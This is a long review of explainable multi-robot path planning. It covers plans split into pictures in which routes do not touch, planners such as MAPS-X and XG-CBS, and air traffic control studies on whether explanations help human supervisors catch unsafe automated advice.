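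In unclear places like these, the supervisor has to follow a line from one end to the other. Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay (1986) studied this skill, called curve tracing. They showed people drawings of curves with two marks and asked whether both marks were on the same curve. People took longer when the marks were further apart along the curve, and traced at about 40 degrees of visual angle per second. At that speed, a picture with 30 routes, each covering 20 degrees of the screen, would take 15 seconds to check, and a plan with 24 pictures would take six minutes. That is slower than a glance but much faster than checking the same robots pair by pair, which would take hours. This estimate may be too optimistic, since the experiments used much simpler drawings than a plan for 30 robots.

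People also vary in how well they can follow tangled lines. *Visual Form Perception Can Be a Cognitive Correlate of Lower Level Math* tested how well teenagers coordinate their eye movements by asking them to follow one of several interweaving curves by eye alone and click on its end. The lines in a valid set of pictures never interweave, so they should be easier to follow than those curves.

The supervisor may also need to follow routes between pictures, since each robot should start a picture where it ended the one before. With 30 robots and 24 pictures, there are 690 positions to compare. A program can compare them instantly, but the supervisor would then be trusting software again. Numbered start and end marks would at least let the supervisor do spot checks.

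The program could make each picture easier to judge by starting a new one whenever two lines come within, say, 3 millimetres of each other on the screen, instead of only when they touch. The supervisor would then never have to decide whether two lines are touching or just close, though the plan would need more pictures.

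## What does it cost to make a plan easy to check?

The greedy method divides a finished plan into pictures in almost no computing time. If that still leaves 24 pictures, only a different plan can reduce the number. Finding one takes more computing time, and its routes are usually longer.

### Why plans with few pictures are hard to find

Almagor and Lahijanian proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a group of agents has any plan that can be shown in a given number of pictures. For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every large case.

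Even a plan that fits in a single picture can be hard to find, because the planner must find routes that never share a cell. Mathematicians had long studied this as the disjoint paths problem. It is NP-hard for just two agents on a directed graph, where some links are one-way, as in a warehouse with one-way aisles. On two-way maps, the hardness proof that Almagor and Lahijanian cite relies on there being no limit on the number of agents.

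The difference matters because robots on most grid maps can drive in both directions. Robertson and Seymour proved in 1995 that on two-way graphs, a program can find disjoint paths for any fixed number of agents in polynomial time, though their general method is far too slow to use. Almagor and Lahijanian point out that a plan with m pictures is m disjoint plans joined end to end. A program could therefore try every possible set of positions at the joins and solve each piece separately. In theory, the problem is manageable for two robots on a two-way floor, but probably not for thirty, because the number of possible sets of positions grows exponentially with the number of robots.

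Ordinary planning is hard too when there are many agents. In *Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Multi-Agent Path Finding on 2D Grids*, Geft examines what makes the fastest plans hard to find. But with a fixed number of agents, ordinary planning stays manageable as the map grows, because a search that plans for all agents together only has to track their positions. With k agents and |V| cells, there are at most |V|ᵏ combinations of positions.

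A search for plans with few pictures also has to remember where the agents have been. Suppose it finds two ways to bring agents A and B to the same positions at the same step, and A went through cell 3,3 in one of them but not in the other. An ordinary planner can discard either one, since the agents' options from there on are identical. Here they differ, because if B enters cell 3,3 later in the same segment, only the first version needs a new picture. For each cell, the search must therefore record which of the k agents has visited it in the current segment, or that none has. That makes k + 1 possibilities per cell, so the number of states can reach

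|V|ᵏ × (k + 1)^|V|

With two agents on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, ordinary planning has 625 combinations of positions, while this formula gives about 530 trillion states. On a 33 by 33 grid, it gives a number with more than 500 digits. Many of these states can never occur, and a good search visits only a tiny fraction of the rest. But the number of states now grows exponentially with the number of cells, so a larger map is a problem even for two agents.

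Research on networks whose links open and close over time has found a similar jump in difficulty. *Interference-free Walks in Time* (2021) studies how to find routes on which agents never meet, although they may use the same places at different times. The problem is polynomial for any constant number of routes if agents may revisit places, but NP-hard for two routes if they may not. Banning revisits also means that a search must keep track of where each agent has been. *In Which Graph Structures Can We Efficiently Find Temporally Disjoint Paths* (2023) mentions an earlier proof that the problem is also NP-hard for two routes that may not share a place even at different times, which is exactly the condition for showing a plan in a single picture.

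### Following closely or taking turns

Almagor and Lahijanian use a shared corridor to show why plans with few pictures tend to be slow. The corridor is n cells long and one cell wide, and k agents must pass through it in the same direction. Each agent has its own start at one end and its own goal at the other.

If the agents follow each other as closely as they can, the last one arrives after n + k steps. But at almost every step, an agent enters a cell that the one ahead has just left, so the plan needs n + k − 1 pictures. If each agent instead enters the corridor only as the one ahead leaves it, the plan takes about nk steps and needs k pictures, one for each agent's trip.

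They compare only these two extremes, but the plans in between are more attractive. Suppose the agents enter h steps apart. An agent then needs h steps to reach the place where the one ahead was when the current picture began, so most pictures can cover h steps. The plan takes n + 1 + (k − 1)h steps and needs k + (n − 1)/h pictures, with the fraction rounded down. For five agents and 20 cells, this gives:

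| Steps between agents | Length of the plan in steps | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 24 |
| 2 | 29 | 14 |
| 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 10 | 61 | 6 |
| 20 | 101 | 5 |

Increasing the gap from one step to two removes ten pictures and makes the plan only four steps longer, but going from six pictures to five adds 40 steps. A supervisor who insists on the fewest possible pictures may therefore get a much longer plan in exchange for removing one picture.

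Some planners encourage agents to follow each other along preferred routes, called highways. Almagor and Lahijanian note that highways are bad for explanations of this kind and suggest making them wide enough for agents to travel side by side. Robots also have to take turns if a corridor is physically wide enough for two but the grid represents it as a single row of cells. On a finer grid they can drive through together, and one picture is enough.

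### How much longer the routes become

To measure the cost on more varied maps, Almagor and Lahijanian ran a simple search that plans for all agents together on standard benchmark maps of 32 by 32 cells. They kept adding agents and lowering the number of pictures allowed. The table gives six of their 24 results.

| Map | Agents | Shortest plan | Plan with fewest pictures | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
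| Empty floor | 4 | 45 steps, 2 pictures | 53 steps, 1 picture | 18% |
| Scattered obstacles | 8 | 43 steps, 4 pictures | 53 steps, 3 pictures | 23% |
| More scattered obstacles | 6 | 57 steps, 4 pictures | 59 steps, 3 pictures | 4% |
| Small rooms | 2 | 46 steps, 2 pictures | 48 steps, 1 picture | 4% |
| Same rooms | 3 | 46 steps, 2 pictures | 76 steps, 1 picture | 65% |
| Other small rooms | 4 | 20 steps, 2 pictures | 31 steps, 1 picture | 55% |

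They concluded that in most cases the plan with the fewest pictures was not significantly longer than the shortest one, but their figures look less favourable. The search saved exactly one picture in each of the 24 cases and made the median plan about 15 per cent longer. In ten cases the plan became more than a fifth longer. The worst cases were on maps with rooms, where agents have to take turns at narrow passages.

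The results also leave out several searches that ran out of time or memory. These were probably the larger and more crowded cases, where a supervisor would most need help.

Almagor and Lahijanian got better results in a test with simulated robots in continuous space. Three disc-shaped robots had to cross a floor with a wide and a narrow passage, and the researchers planned their routes on grids of three different cell widths.

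| Cell width | Shortest plan | Plan with fewest pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | length 38, 7 pictures | length 40, 3 pictures |
| 1 | length 30, 4 pictures | length 31, 2 pictures |
| 0.5 | length 23.5, 8 pictures | length 25.5, 2 pictures |

On the finest grid, a plan about 9 per cent longer than the fastest one needed six fewer pictures. The fastest plan sent robots through the narrow passage one behind another, while the plan with two pictures used both passages. The coarser grids closed the narrow passage because the program blocks any cell that overlaps an obstacle. Finer grids therefore helped both the robots and the supervisor, but halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells the search has to store.

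This was one floor plan with three robots, so it can't show how often a plan can be made easier to check with so little loss of efficiency. It does suggest that the loss depends on the building. If there is a second route, keeping the robots apart may lose little efficiency, but if there is only one door, they have to queue.

### MAPS-X: counting pictures while planning

In continuous space, a program can't list every possible position, so many planners work from random samples. Kottinger and colleagues designed MAPS-X to extend planners of this kind, with the X standing for the planner being extended. In most of their tests, X was RRT (rapidly-exploring random tree), and they called the combination MAPS-RRT.

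RRT treats all the robots as one large system. Each state in its search contains every robot's position, and also its heading or speed where these matter. The search works like this:

1. Start a tree with one state, in which every robot is at its starting position.
2. Pick a random state as a target, and a state already in the tree to grow from.
3. Simulate a short movement of all the robots from there towards the target.
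4. If no robot hits an obstacle or another robot, add the new state to the tree.
5. Repeat until a state has every robot at its goal.

The lazy version of MAPS-X runs this search unchanged until it finds a complete plan, then divides the plan into pictures. If there are too many pictures, it deletes the part of the branch that exceeds the limit and resumes growing the tree.

As it searches, MAPS-X labels each new state with the number of pictures needed to show everything from the starting positions up to that state, and rejects the state if the number is over the limit. This takes less computation than it might seem, because the program only has to compare each new movement with the current picture. Any plan it finds is within the limit and already divided into pictures.

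Both versions are probabilistically complete if the original planner is. This means that if a suitable plan exists, the chance of finding it approaches 100 per cent as the search continues. But supervisors can't wait indefinitely, so Kottinger and colleagues set a time limit of 30 seconds for the open floor and 100 seconds for the others. They ran each test 200 times.

| Floor and robots | Version | Pictures allowed | Runs solved | Mean time when solved |
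|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, two cars | MAPS-RRT | No limit | 100% | 4 s |
| Open floor, two cars | Lazy | No limit | 100% | 3 s |
| Open floor, two cars | MAPS-RRT | 1 | 90.5% | 9 s |
| Open floor, two cars | Lazy | 1 | 7.2% | 12 s |
| Congested floor, two cars | MAPS-RRT | 1 | 85% | 26.9 s |
| Congested floor, two cars | Lazy | 1 | 0% | – |
| Hallway, three robots | MAPS-RRT | No limit | 100% | 4.2 s |
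| Hallway, three robots | MAPS-RRT | 3 | 100% | 4.4 s |
| Hallway, three robots | MAPS-RRT | 2 | 100% | 6.2 s |
| Hallway, three robots | MAPS-RRT | 1 | 93.5% | 23.6 s |

The lazy version is slightly faster when the number of pictures is unlimited, because it skips the counting, but it almost always fails when only one picture is allowed. On the open floor, a random search tends to produce plans in which the two cars' routes cross, and the lazy version checks for this only after finishing a plan. MAPS-RRT rejects a crossing as soon as it appears and spends the rest of its time on routes that could still work.

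In the hallway, reducing the limit from three pictures to two added about two seconds, and reducing it to one added another 17. As in the corridor, the last reduction added the most time. The times also varied widely from run to run, so a supervisor couldn't rely on the averages.

None of these tests had more than three robots. MAPS-X plans for all robots at once, and the main weakness of this approach is that the number of possible joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. In their 2023 summary, Kottinger and colleagues say they developed their other planner for this reason.

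### Explanation-guided conflict-based search

The other planner, XG-CBS, plans on the grid, one agent at a time. It extends conflict-based search, which Sharon, Stern and colleagues described in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* (2015). When two agents' planned paths collide, ordinary conflict-based search splits into two branches, each banning a different one of the two agents from that cell at that time.

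Kottinger and colleagues added a second kind of conflict. If a plan has no collisions but needs more pictures than the limit allows, the program examines each cut the greedy method had to make. At every cut, some agent enters a cell that another agent has already visited in the same segment. This is a segmentation conflict, and the program again creates two branches. Each branch bans one of the two agents from the cell at the time of that agent's visit.

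In the two-robot example from the previous section, A passes through cell 2,2 at time 2 and B enters it at time 4. If the limit is one picture, one branch bans A from the cell at time 2, and the other bans B from it at time 4.

Ordinary conflict-based search usually continues with the branch that has the shortest total path length. XG-CBS instead continues with the branch whose plan needs the fewest pictures, and uses path length only to break ties. Unfinished plans may still contain collisions, so XG-CBS treats a collision as the end of a segment when it counts pictures.

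The method is complete, meaning it finds a plan within the limit whenever one exists, provided the search for each agent's new path is complete too. A plan that fits the limit can't contain every one of the contacts that forced the cuts, or it would also need too many pictures. At least one of the bans therefore leaves that plan reachable. The program also limits the length of paths, so the number of branches is finite and the search must eventually find a valid plan. With thirty agents, however, the search can take far longer than anyone will wait.

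### Four ways to replan one agent

Much depends on how XG-CBS finds the new path after a ban. Kottinger and colleagues tried four methods:

| Search | What it prefers | Remembers visited cells? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | The shortest path | No | Yes |
| XG-A* | The fewest pictures | Yes | Yes |
| WXG-A* | A weighted mix of both | Yes | Yes |
| SR-A* | The shortest path that needs no new cut | No | No |

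A*, the standard method for finding shortest paths, is fast, but it responds to a ban with the smallest change that satisfies it. If robot A may not be in cell 2,2 at time 2, A* makes it wait one step and drive through at time 3, so its line still touches B's. Robot A could keep the lines apart by driving around B's goal, which takes six moves instead of two. But waiting one, two or three steps is quicker than that, so the program has to ban each of these waits before A* returns the detour.

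XG-A* takes the other agents' paths into account and tries every path that keeps the plan to one picture before any that needs two, so it would find A's detour straight away. To do this, it has to store the cells that the agent has visited in the current segment. It can also waste a lot of time, because even when no one-picture path reaches the agent's goal, it tries them all before moving on to paths that need two.

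WXG-A* combines the two aims. It gives each partial path the score

w × (number of pictures) + (1 − w) × (path length)

and continues with the path that has the lowest score. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a good value is hard to choose because paths have many more steps than pictures. Suppose one route takes 20 steps and needs three pictures, and another takes 26 steps and needs two. With w = 0.5, the scores are 11.5 and 14, so the search prefers the shorter route. It switches to the route with fewer pictures only when w is above 6/7, or about 0.86. On another map the switch would come at a different value.

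SR-A*, where SR stands for "segmentation respecting", avoids the memory problem by treating any cell that another agent visits during a segment as an obstacle for the whole segment. When SR-A* plans a path for A, all three cells on B's route are off limits from time 1 to time 5, even though B is in only one of them at a time. The new path then can't touch any other agent's line within a picture, and the program doesn't have to remember visited cells. This makes SR-A* incomplete, because it never considers a path that would need one more cut, even if the supervisor's limit would allow it.

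The choice between A* and XG-A* depends heavily on the map, as two of the group's examples show. In one, four agents crossed a road junction, and XG-CBS with XG-A* found a plan with one picture in 0.05 seconds, while the version with A* found none in 15 minutes. In the other, A* cut six pictures to two in 0.44 seconds, while XG-A* failed to do so in 15 minutes. The first problem required long detours, while the second required only small changes to the shortest paths.

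### From 24 pictures to six

For a broader comparison, Kottinger and colleagues ran 100 problems for each of 11 combinations of grid size and number of agents, from four agents on a 9 by 9 grid to 30 on a 33 by 33 grid. They first solved each problem with ordinary conflict-based search and counted the pictures the plan needed. They next used XG-CBS to look for a plan with the same number of pictures, and then for plans with fewer and fewer, until it reached a five-minute limit.

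XG-A* did better than A* on the smallest grid with 12 agents, the most crowded case. On the 33 by 33 grid, XG-A* and WXG-A* nearly always ran out of time even with ten agents, so the group left them out. A* still reduced the number of pictures somewhat on that grid.

SR-A* did best on the large grid. With 30 agents, it reduced the number of pictures from about 24 to six. It also solved about as many problems as ordinary conflict-based search in about the same time, and was sometimes faster. This surprised Kottinger and colleagues because XG-CBS was solving a much harder problem. The likely reason is that SR-A* rules out many paths, which leaves fewer to search.

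The robots' paths became longer, as expected. The average computing times cover only the runs that found a solution. Even so, these results are the best evidence that planning for few pictures can work with dozens of agents. Losing completeness seems a minor drawback, because a complete search that runs out of time is no more useful to a supervisor than an incomplete one that fails.

The 2024 journal article by Almagor and colleagues brings together the hardness results, the search that plans for all agents at once, and XG-CBS with four ways to replan. In it, they call XG-CBS centralized because it runs on one computer with full knowledge of all the agents. In 2022 they had called it decentralized because it plans each agent's path separately. The later description is the better guide to whether robots could work out such a plan among themselves.

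### What has changed since

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct successor to these planners that minimises the number of pictures. Work on explaining plans has continued in other directions. *Flexible, Lifelong, Explainable, and Robust Solutions for Multi-Agent Path Finding Problems* (Bogatarkan, 2026), for instance, treats explanation as one of several demands on practical planners, alongside robustness and the ability to keep handling new tasks.

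Ordinary planners have become much faster, often by giving up on the shortest plan. *Divide and Collapse* (Salzman, 2026) reports that plans from fast modern planners often contain pointless movements, such as a robot driving to the next cell and straight back. Removing as many of these movements as possible is NP-hard, because a robot that waits instead of moving may block another robot. Salzman's program first finds the robots that could never get in each other's way, whichever of these movements it removes, and handles each of them alone, so it needs a joint search only for the rest. The full version, which passes the hardest cases to an earlier program, was typically 10.5 times as fast as that program.

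This kind of clean-up should also help a supervisor, although Salzman's aim is to save energy. Replacing a loop with a wait never increases the number of pictures a plan needs. The pictures from the start and end of the loop already show the robot in the cell where it will now wait. In any picture between them, the robot stays in that cell the whole time, so no other robot can enter it. The line for the loop also disappears from the drawing.

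*Decoupling Geometric Planning and Execution in Scalable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Salanova, Montijano and Mahulea, 2026) presents the recent planner most similar to XG-CBS. The planner routes robots one at a time and adds a penalty for entering any cell on an already planned route, even if the two robots would be there at different times. The penalty is higher for cells that the earlier robot reaches late in its journey, because the later robot might have to wait a long time for them. During execution, the robots queue for the cells they still share.

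Salanova and colleagues tested this method with up to 1,000 agents, and computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The method solved every problem in which each robot could still reach its goal with the earlier robots already parked at theirs. They aimed to reduce waiting, and measured success, computing time and total travel time, but not the number of pictures. Penalties like these would probably reduce that number on an open floor, where a short detour keeps two routes apart, but they would do little in a single corridor. It would be easy to test this by cutting the resulting plans with the greedy method and comparing them with plans from other fast planners.

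### Are six crowded pictures easier to check than 24 sparse ones?

For some uses, the index measures exactly what matters. Kottinger and colleagues suggest designing circuit boards with the same methods. Tracks on one layer of a board can't cross, so one fewer segment could mean one fewer layer, and each layer has a definite price. The time it takes to check a picture, however, varies with what is in it.

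A rough calculation shows when fewer pictures should help. Suppose a supervisor needs c seconds to get oriented in each new picture and then follows every line at a steady speed. Cutting a plan into more pictures doesn't make its routes any longer, so the total time is

c × (number of pictures) + (time to follow all the routes once)

If c is 5 seconds and following all the routes takes 15, checking 24 pictures takes 135 seconds. If the six-picture plan has routes a fifth longer, checking it takes 48 seconds. On these assumptions, fewer pictures are better, mainly because the supervisor has to orient themselves less often.

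But lines in a crowded picture are harder to follow, and crowding increases quickly. If every line in a picture becomes twice as long, there are roughly four times as many places where two lines might come close. For a whole plan, the number of close passes is therefore roughly proportional to

(total length of the routes)² ÷ (number of pictures)

By this estimate, six pictures contain four times as many close passes as 24 pictures of equally long routes, or nearly six times as many if the routes in the six pictures are a fifth longer. The supervisor has to look carefully at each close pass. If each look takes half a second and the 24 pictures contain 60 close passes in total, the six pictures with longer routes contain about 345. Checking the extra close passes takes more than two minutes, which is longer than the time saved on getting oriented.

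XG-CBS doesn't divide a plan evenly among its pictures, either. In one of the group's examples, it reduced a plan for nine robots from seven pictures to two, but the first covers steps 0 to 6 and the second covers steps 6 to 38.

XG-A* may also make plans harder to check in a way the index doesn't measure. If the other agents' paths already force a cut at some moment, XG-A* places any new contact at that moment when it can, because a contact there adds no picture. Contacts therefore cluster at the cuts, and no picture shows the moves made there unless consecutive pictures share a time step.

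A planner such as SR-A* could allow for crowding by blocking the cells next to those another agent visits, as well as the visited cells themselves. This would leave a visible gap between all the lines in a picture, but routes would become even longer, and the search would fail more often on a busy floor. A supervisor might still prefer ten clear pictures to six crowded ones.

Whether longer routes are worth it also depends on how often the robots will use the plan. In the example with four agents on an empty floor, using one picture instead of two made the plan eight steps longer. If a step takes one second and the second picture takes 20 seconds to check, the job finishes 12 seconds earlier with the one-picture plan. But if the robots repeat the plan every day, the supervisor saves 20 seconds once and the robots lose eight seconds on every run. The faster plan with two pictures is therefore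 the better choice if the robots will run it three or more times.

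## Do explanations help supervisors judge plans correctly?

An explanation is useful to a supervisor only if it improves their decisions. Researchers could test this by showing people safe and unsafe plans, some as videos or logs and others as series of pictures, and recording which plans they approve and how long they take. With a good explanation, people should approve more of the safe plans and reject more of the unsafe ones, or do equally well in less time.

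The two kinds of mistake need separate counts, because unsafe plans are rare and an overall score can hide them. Suppose a supervisor checks 100 plans, ten of them unsafe, in each of two formats. The results here are invented:

| Format | Safe plans approved | Unsafe plans rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 88 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 92 |
| Pictures | 80 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 89 |

The supervisor made more correct decisions overall with the video than with the pictures, but approved six unsafe plans with the video and only one with the pictures. Someone who approved every plan without looking would make 90 correct decisions, which is also more than the supervisor made with the pictures.

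As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether explanations help supervisors judge multi-robot motion plans correctly. In *MAPS-X*, Kottinger and colleagues wrote that one of their plans is difficult for a person to validate but that this "becomes easy" with two pictures. But their experiments tested the planner, as did those in the 2020 paper by Almagor and Lahijanian and the 2022 paper by Kottinger and colleagues. The 2024 journal version does not appear to add a test with people. In *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, Zou and Borst (2025) describe that version, alongside the earlier papers, as a way to show that a plan is feasible, and mention no trial with people. The survey by Muppasani and colleagues asked only which explanation format people preferred and how clear they found it.

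The test would be slightly awkward to run because a correct program produces no pictures for a plan in which two agents meet in one cell. Researchers would need a deliberately faulty program that sometimes cuts a plan too late and leaves two lines touching. They could also include plans where two agents swap places between pictures, to see whether participants notice.

They would also need many unsafe plans. A person who misses a proportion p of unsafe plans will catch all n in a test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who misses one in ten would still catch all of 30 unsafe plans about 4 per cent of the time, so a perfect score on 30 is only fairly good evidence that the person misses fewer than one in ten. Similarly good evidence that the person misses fewer than one in a hundred would require about 300 unsafe plans without a miss.

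### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The nearest evidence comes from air traffic control, where researchers have tested how controllers respond when software proposes a solution to a single conflict.

The MUFASA project tested whether controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own way of working. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes how 16 controllers received advice that was sometimes a disguised replay of their own earlier solution. They accepted these replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays, or 23.8 per cent, according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page about the follow-up project.

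Controllers who rejected a replay of their own earlier solution were not necessarily wrong, since most conflicts have several good solutions and a controller may prefer a different one on another day. The acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of whether people judge advice correctly.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in a follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), which considered whether controllers were inconsistent, distrusted machines, or did not understand the advice. Fourteen Swedish controllers first solved the same conflict by hand four times, with other traffic scenarios in between to hide the repetition. Two weeks later they saw the conflict again, with advice based on either their own solutions or a colleague's.

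Nine of the 14 were trainees, who tested two displays. Both displays marked the headings that would lead to a conflict, but one covered only the aircraft's current speed while the other covered all its possible speeds. The trainees said the fuller display made the reasons for the advice much easier to understand, though it was also more cluttered. Which display they used made no difference to how often they accepted the advice. Across both displays, they accepted 26 of 36 proposals. They accepted 14 of the 18 based on their own solutions and 12 of the 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

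The other five were experienced controllers. The researchers told them that some advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The five accepted 19 of 20 proposals, whatever the stated source. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer, although only the label differed.

Inconsistency remained a plausible explanation for the rejected replays. Ten of the 14 participants had been consistent, by at least one definition, all four times they solved the conflict, but they differed widely in what they kept constant. One might always turn the same aircraft, while another might always send the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one.

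These findings concern whether people like or accept advice. Westin and colleagues told the controllers that every proposal would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. No proposal was unsafe, so the study could not show whether the fuller display would have helped controllers catch an unsafe one.

### More explanation without more agreement

In a later project, MAHALO, Westin and colleagues varied the explanation as well as the advice. They ran the experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict.

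The advice came from a model of the individual controller, a model of the group, or a program that ignored both and looked for the best solution by fixed criteria. It also came with three amounts of explanation:

- a line showing the proposed heading;
- the line and a diagram of the safe and unsafe headings and speeds;
- the line, the diagram and a short text that gave the reason and the distance at which the aircraft would pass.

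The researchers expected more explanation to make controllers respond more favourably. They found no significant overall effect, and responses tended to be less favourable with more explanation. They argue convincingly that the fuller explanations made it easier to see how far apart the software's plan would keep the two aircraft, so controllers could compare that distance with the one they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers typically left the software's distance unchanged if it was close to their usual one, and changed it by 2.57 nautical miles if it was not.

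Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help users decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that understanding a solution better need not make users agree with it more. This is a good standard for supervisors too. An explanation that leads them to approve more plans, whether good or bad, makes them more compliant and possibly less safe.

Personal advice, modelled on each controller's own solutions, also had mixed effects. Controllers rated it highly in both Swedish scenarios, but in one Italian scenario they preferred the optimised advice. When they saw only the line, they also rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice. The personal models were weak because each had only six examples per scenario and most controllers were inconsistent about which aircraft they turned and in which direction.

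### Experts who preferred the bare solution

The ARTIMATION project compared three ways of presenting a computed solution. Hurter and colleagues tested them with 11 experts, mostly air traffic control instructors, and 10 students about to start work in control centres. The simplest display showed the new routes, the instructions in the order to give them, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The second added a heat map of the routes the program had explored, with green for safe areas and red for conflicts. The third, a storyboard, showed the solution step by step, along with an alternative and the latest moment to act.

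For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, drew the solution they would use and answered questions. Overall, participants understood the simple display better than the storyboard. In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the simple display because it was clear and let them decide faster. Students liked the look of the heat map, but six of the ten would choose the simple display in future.

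Experts may have preferred the simple display because it resembled their usual tools and they had little training with the others. The published results come from questionnaires, brain recordings and interviews, not from scores for the solutions that people drew, so they are strong evidence of what experts want under time pressure but much weaker evidence of what makes them accurate.

The experts' choice is less of a rejection of explanation than it seems. Although the simple display gave no reasons, it showed the smallest distance between the aircraft, which is what someone checking for a conflict most needs. A series of pictures with no touching lines shows how close two routes come within each picture, but not how close the agents themselves come, since they may be there at different times.

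Hurter and colleagues recommend using explanations in training, in planning or after the event, but not in urgent decisions. Approving a warehouse plan while the robots stand still is closer to planning than to keeping aircraft apart, so their advice is compatible with using pictures for that approval.

### When the automation is wrong

None of these trials measured whether people catch bad advice. Experiments on automation bias do, and their results are discouraging.

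In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers software that warned of conflicts between aircraft in simulated traffic. When the software was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured the effect with students in a simplified flying task. Some had an aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

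These students were not professionals and were not detecting conflicts, but the controller trials show signs of the same habit. In the 2015 study by Westin and colleagues, two participants acknowledged accepting advice they disagreed with, and one said they "had no reason to distrust" it. The paper describes the experienced controllers as apparently following an "accept all" strategy. That was reasonable in a simulation where they knew all the advice was safe, but a supervisor who has approved a thousand good plans in a row may also come to assume that every plan is safe.

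Participants in the ARTIMATION trial also warned that controllers who came to trust such a tool might follow its suggestions without checking them, and lose vigilance and skill over time. Some students said that a proposal different from their own made them doubt their solution.

It is unclear whether pictures of a plan would strengthen or weaken this bias. They give the supervisor something to check besides the software's assurance, and anyone who looks can see where one line touches another. But Westin and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-designed explanations increased trust and also hid the automation's errors. Supervisors who see only pictures without touching lines for months may stop looking carefully. A realistic trial would therefore have to make unsafe plans rare, which is expensive because participants would have to check hundreds of safe plans to see a few unsafe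 ones.

### Showing the safe options

Software can also show controllers which actions are safe and leave the choice to them. Researchers call the set of safe actions the solution space. The diagram in the MAHALO trial showed this space, as did both displays in the MUFASA follow-up.

To use the diagram, a controller selects an aircraft and sees a ring of possible headings around it, with slower speeds nearer the centre. Red areas mark the combinations of heading and speed that would bring it too close to another aircraft. Let r be the distance between the two aircraft, and θ the angle between the direction of the other aircraft and the direction in which the selected one moves relative to it. If both keep a steady course while they approach each other, the distance at their closest point is

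d = r × sin θ

A velocity is unsafe if d is less than 5 nautical miles. This rules out every relative direction within about 14.5 degrees of the other aircraft when the two are 20 miles apart, and within 30 degrees when they are 10 miles apart. The red area is therefore a wedge that widens as the aircraft approach, so a controller can see that fewer safe velocities remain.

Zou and colleagues describe two related displays. One marks the stretches of an aircraft's planned route where conflicts would occur, and the other shows where a controller could add a single turning point without causing a conflict or too much delay. These ideas have reached at least one control room. In 2024 the Maastricht centre introduced LORD, a display based on the diagram of headings and speeds.

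Such a display makes a proposal easy to judge, because the controller can see whether the proposed heading lies in a red area, how close it is to the edge, and what else would work. However, it covers only one aircraft's next move and assumes the others keep going as expected. Suppose A flies north and B flies south, straight at each other. Either could safely turn west if the other carried on, but if both turn west by the same angle, they still meet. The software therefore has to redraw the options after each decision, and a set of such diagrams cannot replace a check on a joint plan.

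One experiment with this kind of display comes closest to the missing test. Sixteen people supervised automated advice that could be wrong because of faulty aircraft data, and had to intervene when necessary. In a complex traffic scenario, they were better at finding and diagnosing the faults when the display showed which aircraft was responsible for each red area. But that display also seemed to encourage them to override the automation whether or not anything was wrong. This suggests that more insight can help people reject bad advice but also make them less willing to accept good advice.

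### A planner that searches the same space

Zou and colleagues turned the solution space from a display into a planning method. Their planner divides the sector into cells 2.5 nautical miles wide and works like this:

1. Find every cell the aircraft could fly to in a straight line without a conflict, without turning more than 60 degrees.
2. Continue from the reachable cell that promises the shortest total flight time.
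3. Repeat until the aircraft reaches its exit point, with up to five turns on the way.

The planner routes aircraft one at a time, treating those already routed as moving obstacles. A controller can see the branching paths the planner explored, the cells it could reach, and the areas that other aircraft blocked. Earlier displays allowed only one turning point, which often isn't enough in heavy traffic.

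The researchers tested the planner in a simulation of a Dutch sector, with 20 aircraft at the same level and random routes that crossed up to about 100 times. They ran each of 50 scenarios with and without a closed area in the middle. The fastest version found a conflict-free route for 98.95 per cent of the aircraft, with an average delay of about 15 seconds. With only one turning point allowed, 91.25 per cent of the aircraft got a conflict-free route.

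Even in the better result, 21 of 2,000 aircraft had no safe route. The simulation left them on their original course and recorded a failure. In a real sector, a controller would have to step in for these aircraft, in the most difficult traffic.

Another version lets controllers accept more delay in exchange for more distance between aircraft, which matters because the MAHALO trial found that controllers prefer different distances. With 20 aircraft, a strong preference for distance raised the average of the smallest distances between pairs by only about two miles, from 39.2 to 41.1, but increased the average delay nearly sixfold, from 12.6 to 74 seconds.

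None of these tests involved controllers. Zou and colleagues call their method interpretable in the sense that someone can trace its steps, and they leave the separate question of whether controllers understand it to future experiments. The simulation also assumes constant speeds, a single level and instant turns.

### Understanding a planner and catching its mistakes

Other experiments have measured understanding directly. Zou and Borst used six levels of visual detail to show 40 non-experts how path-planning programs work. With more detail, people understood the programs more correctly and with more confidence, but some levels confused them, especially when a program did something unexpected. *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* reports a smaller experiment in which ten people supervised automated rerouting of aircraft. When they had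 more information about the constraints on the program, they understood its decisions better and also felt that they did.

People can learn how a planner works from visual explanations. Someone who knows that a planner is designed to choose the shortest safe route may spot a strange detour, but could still overlook a conflict between two routes.

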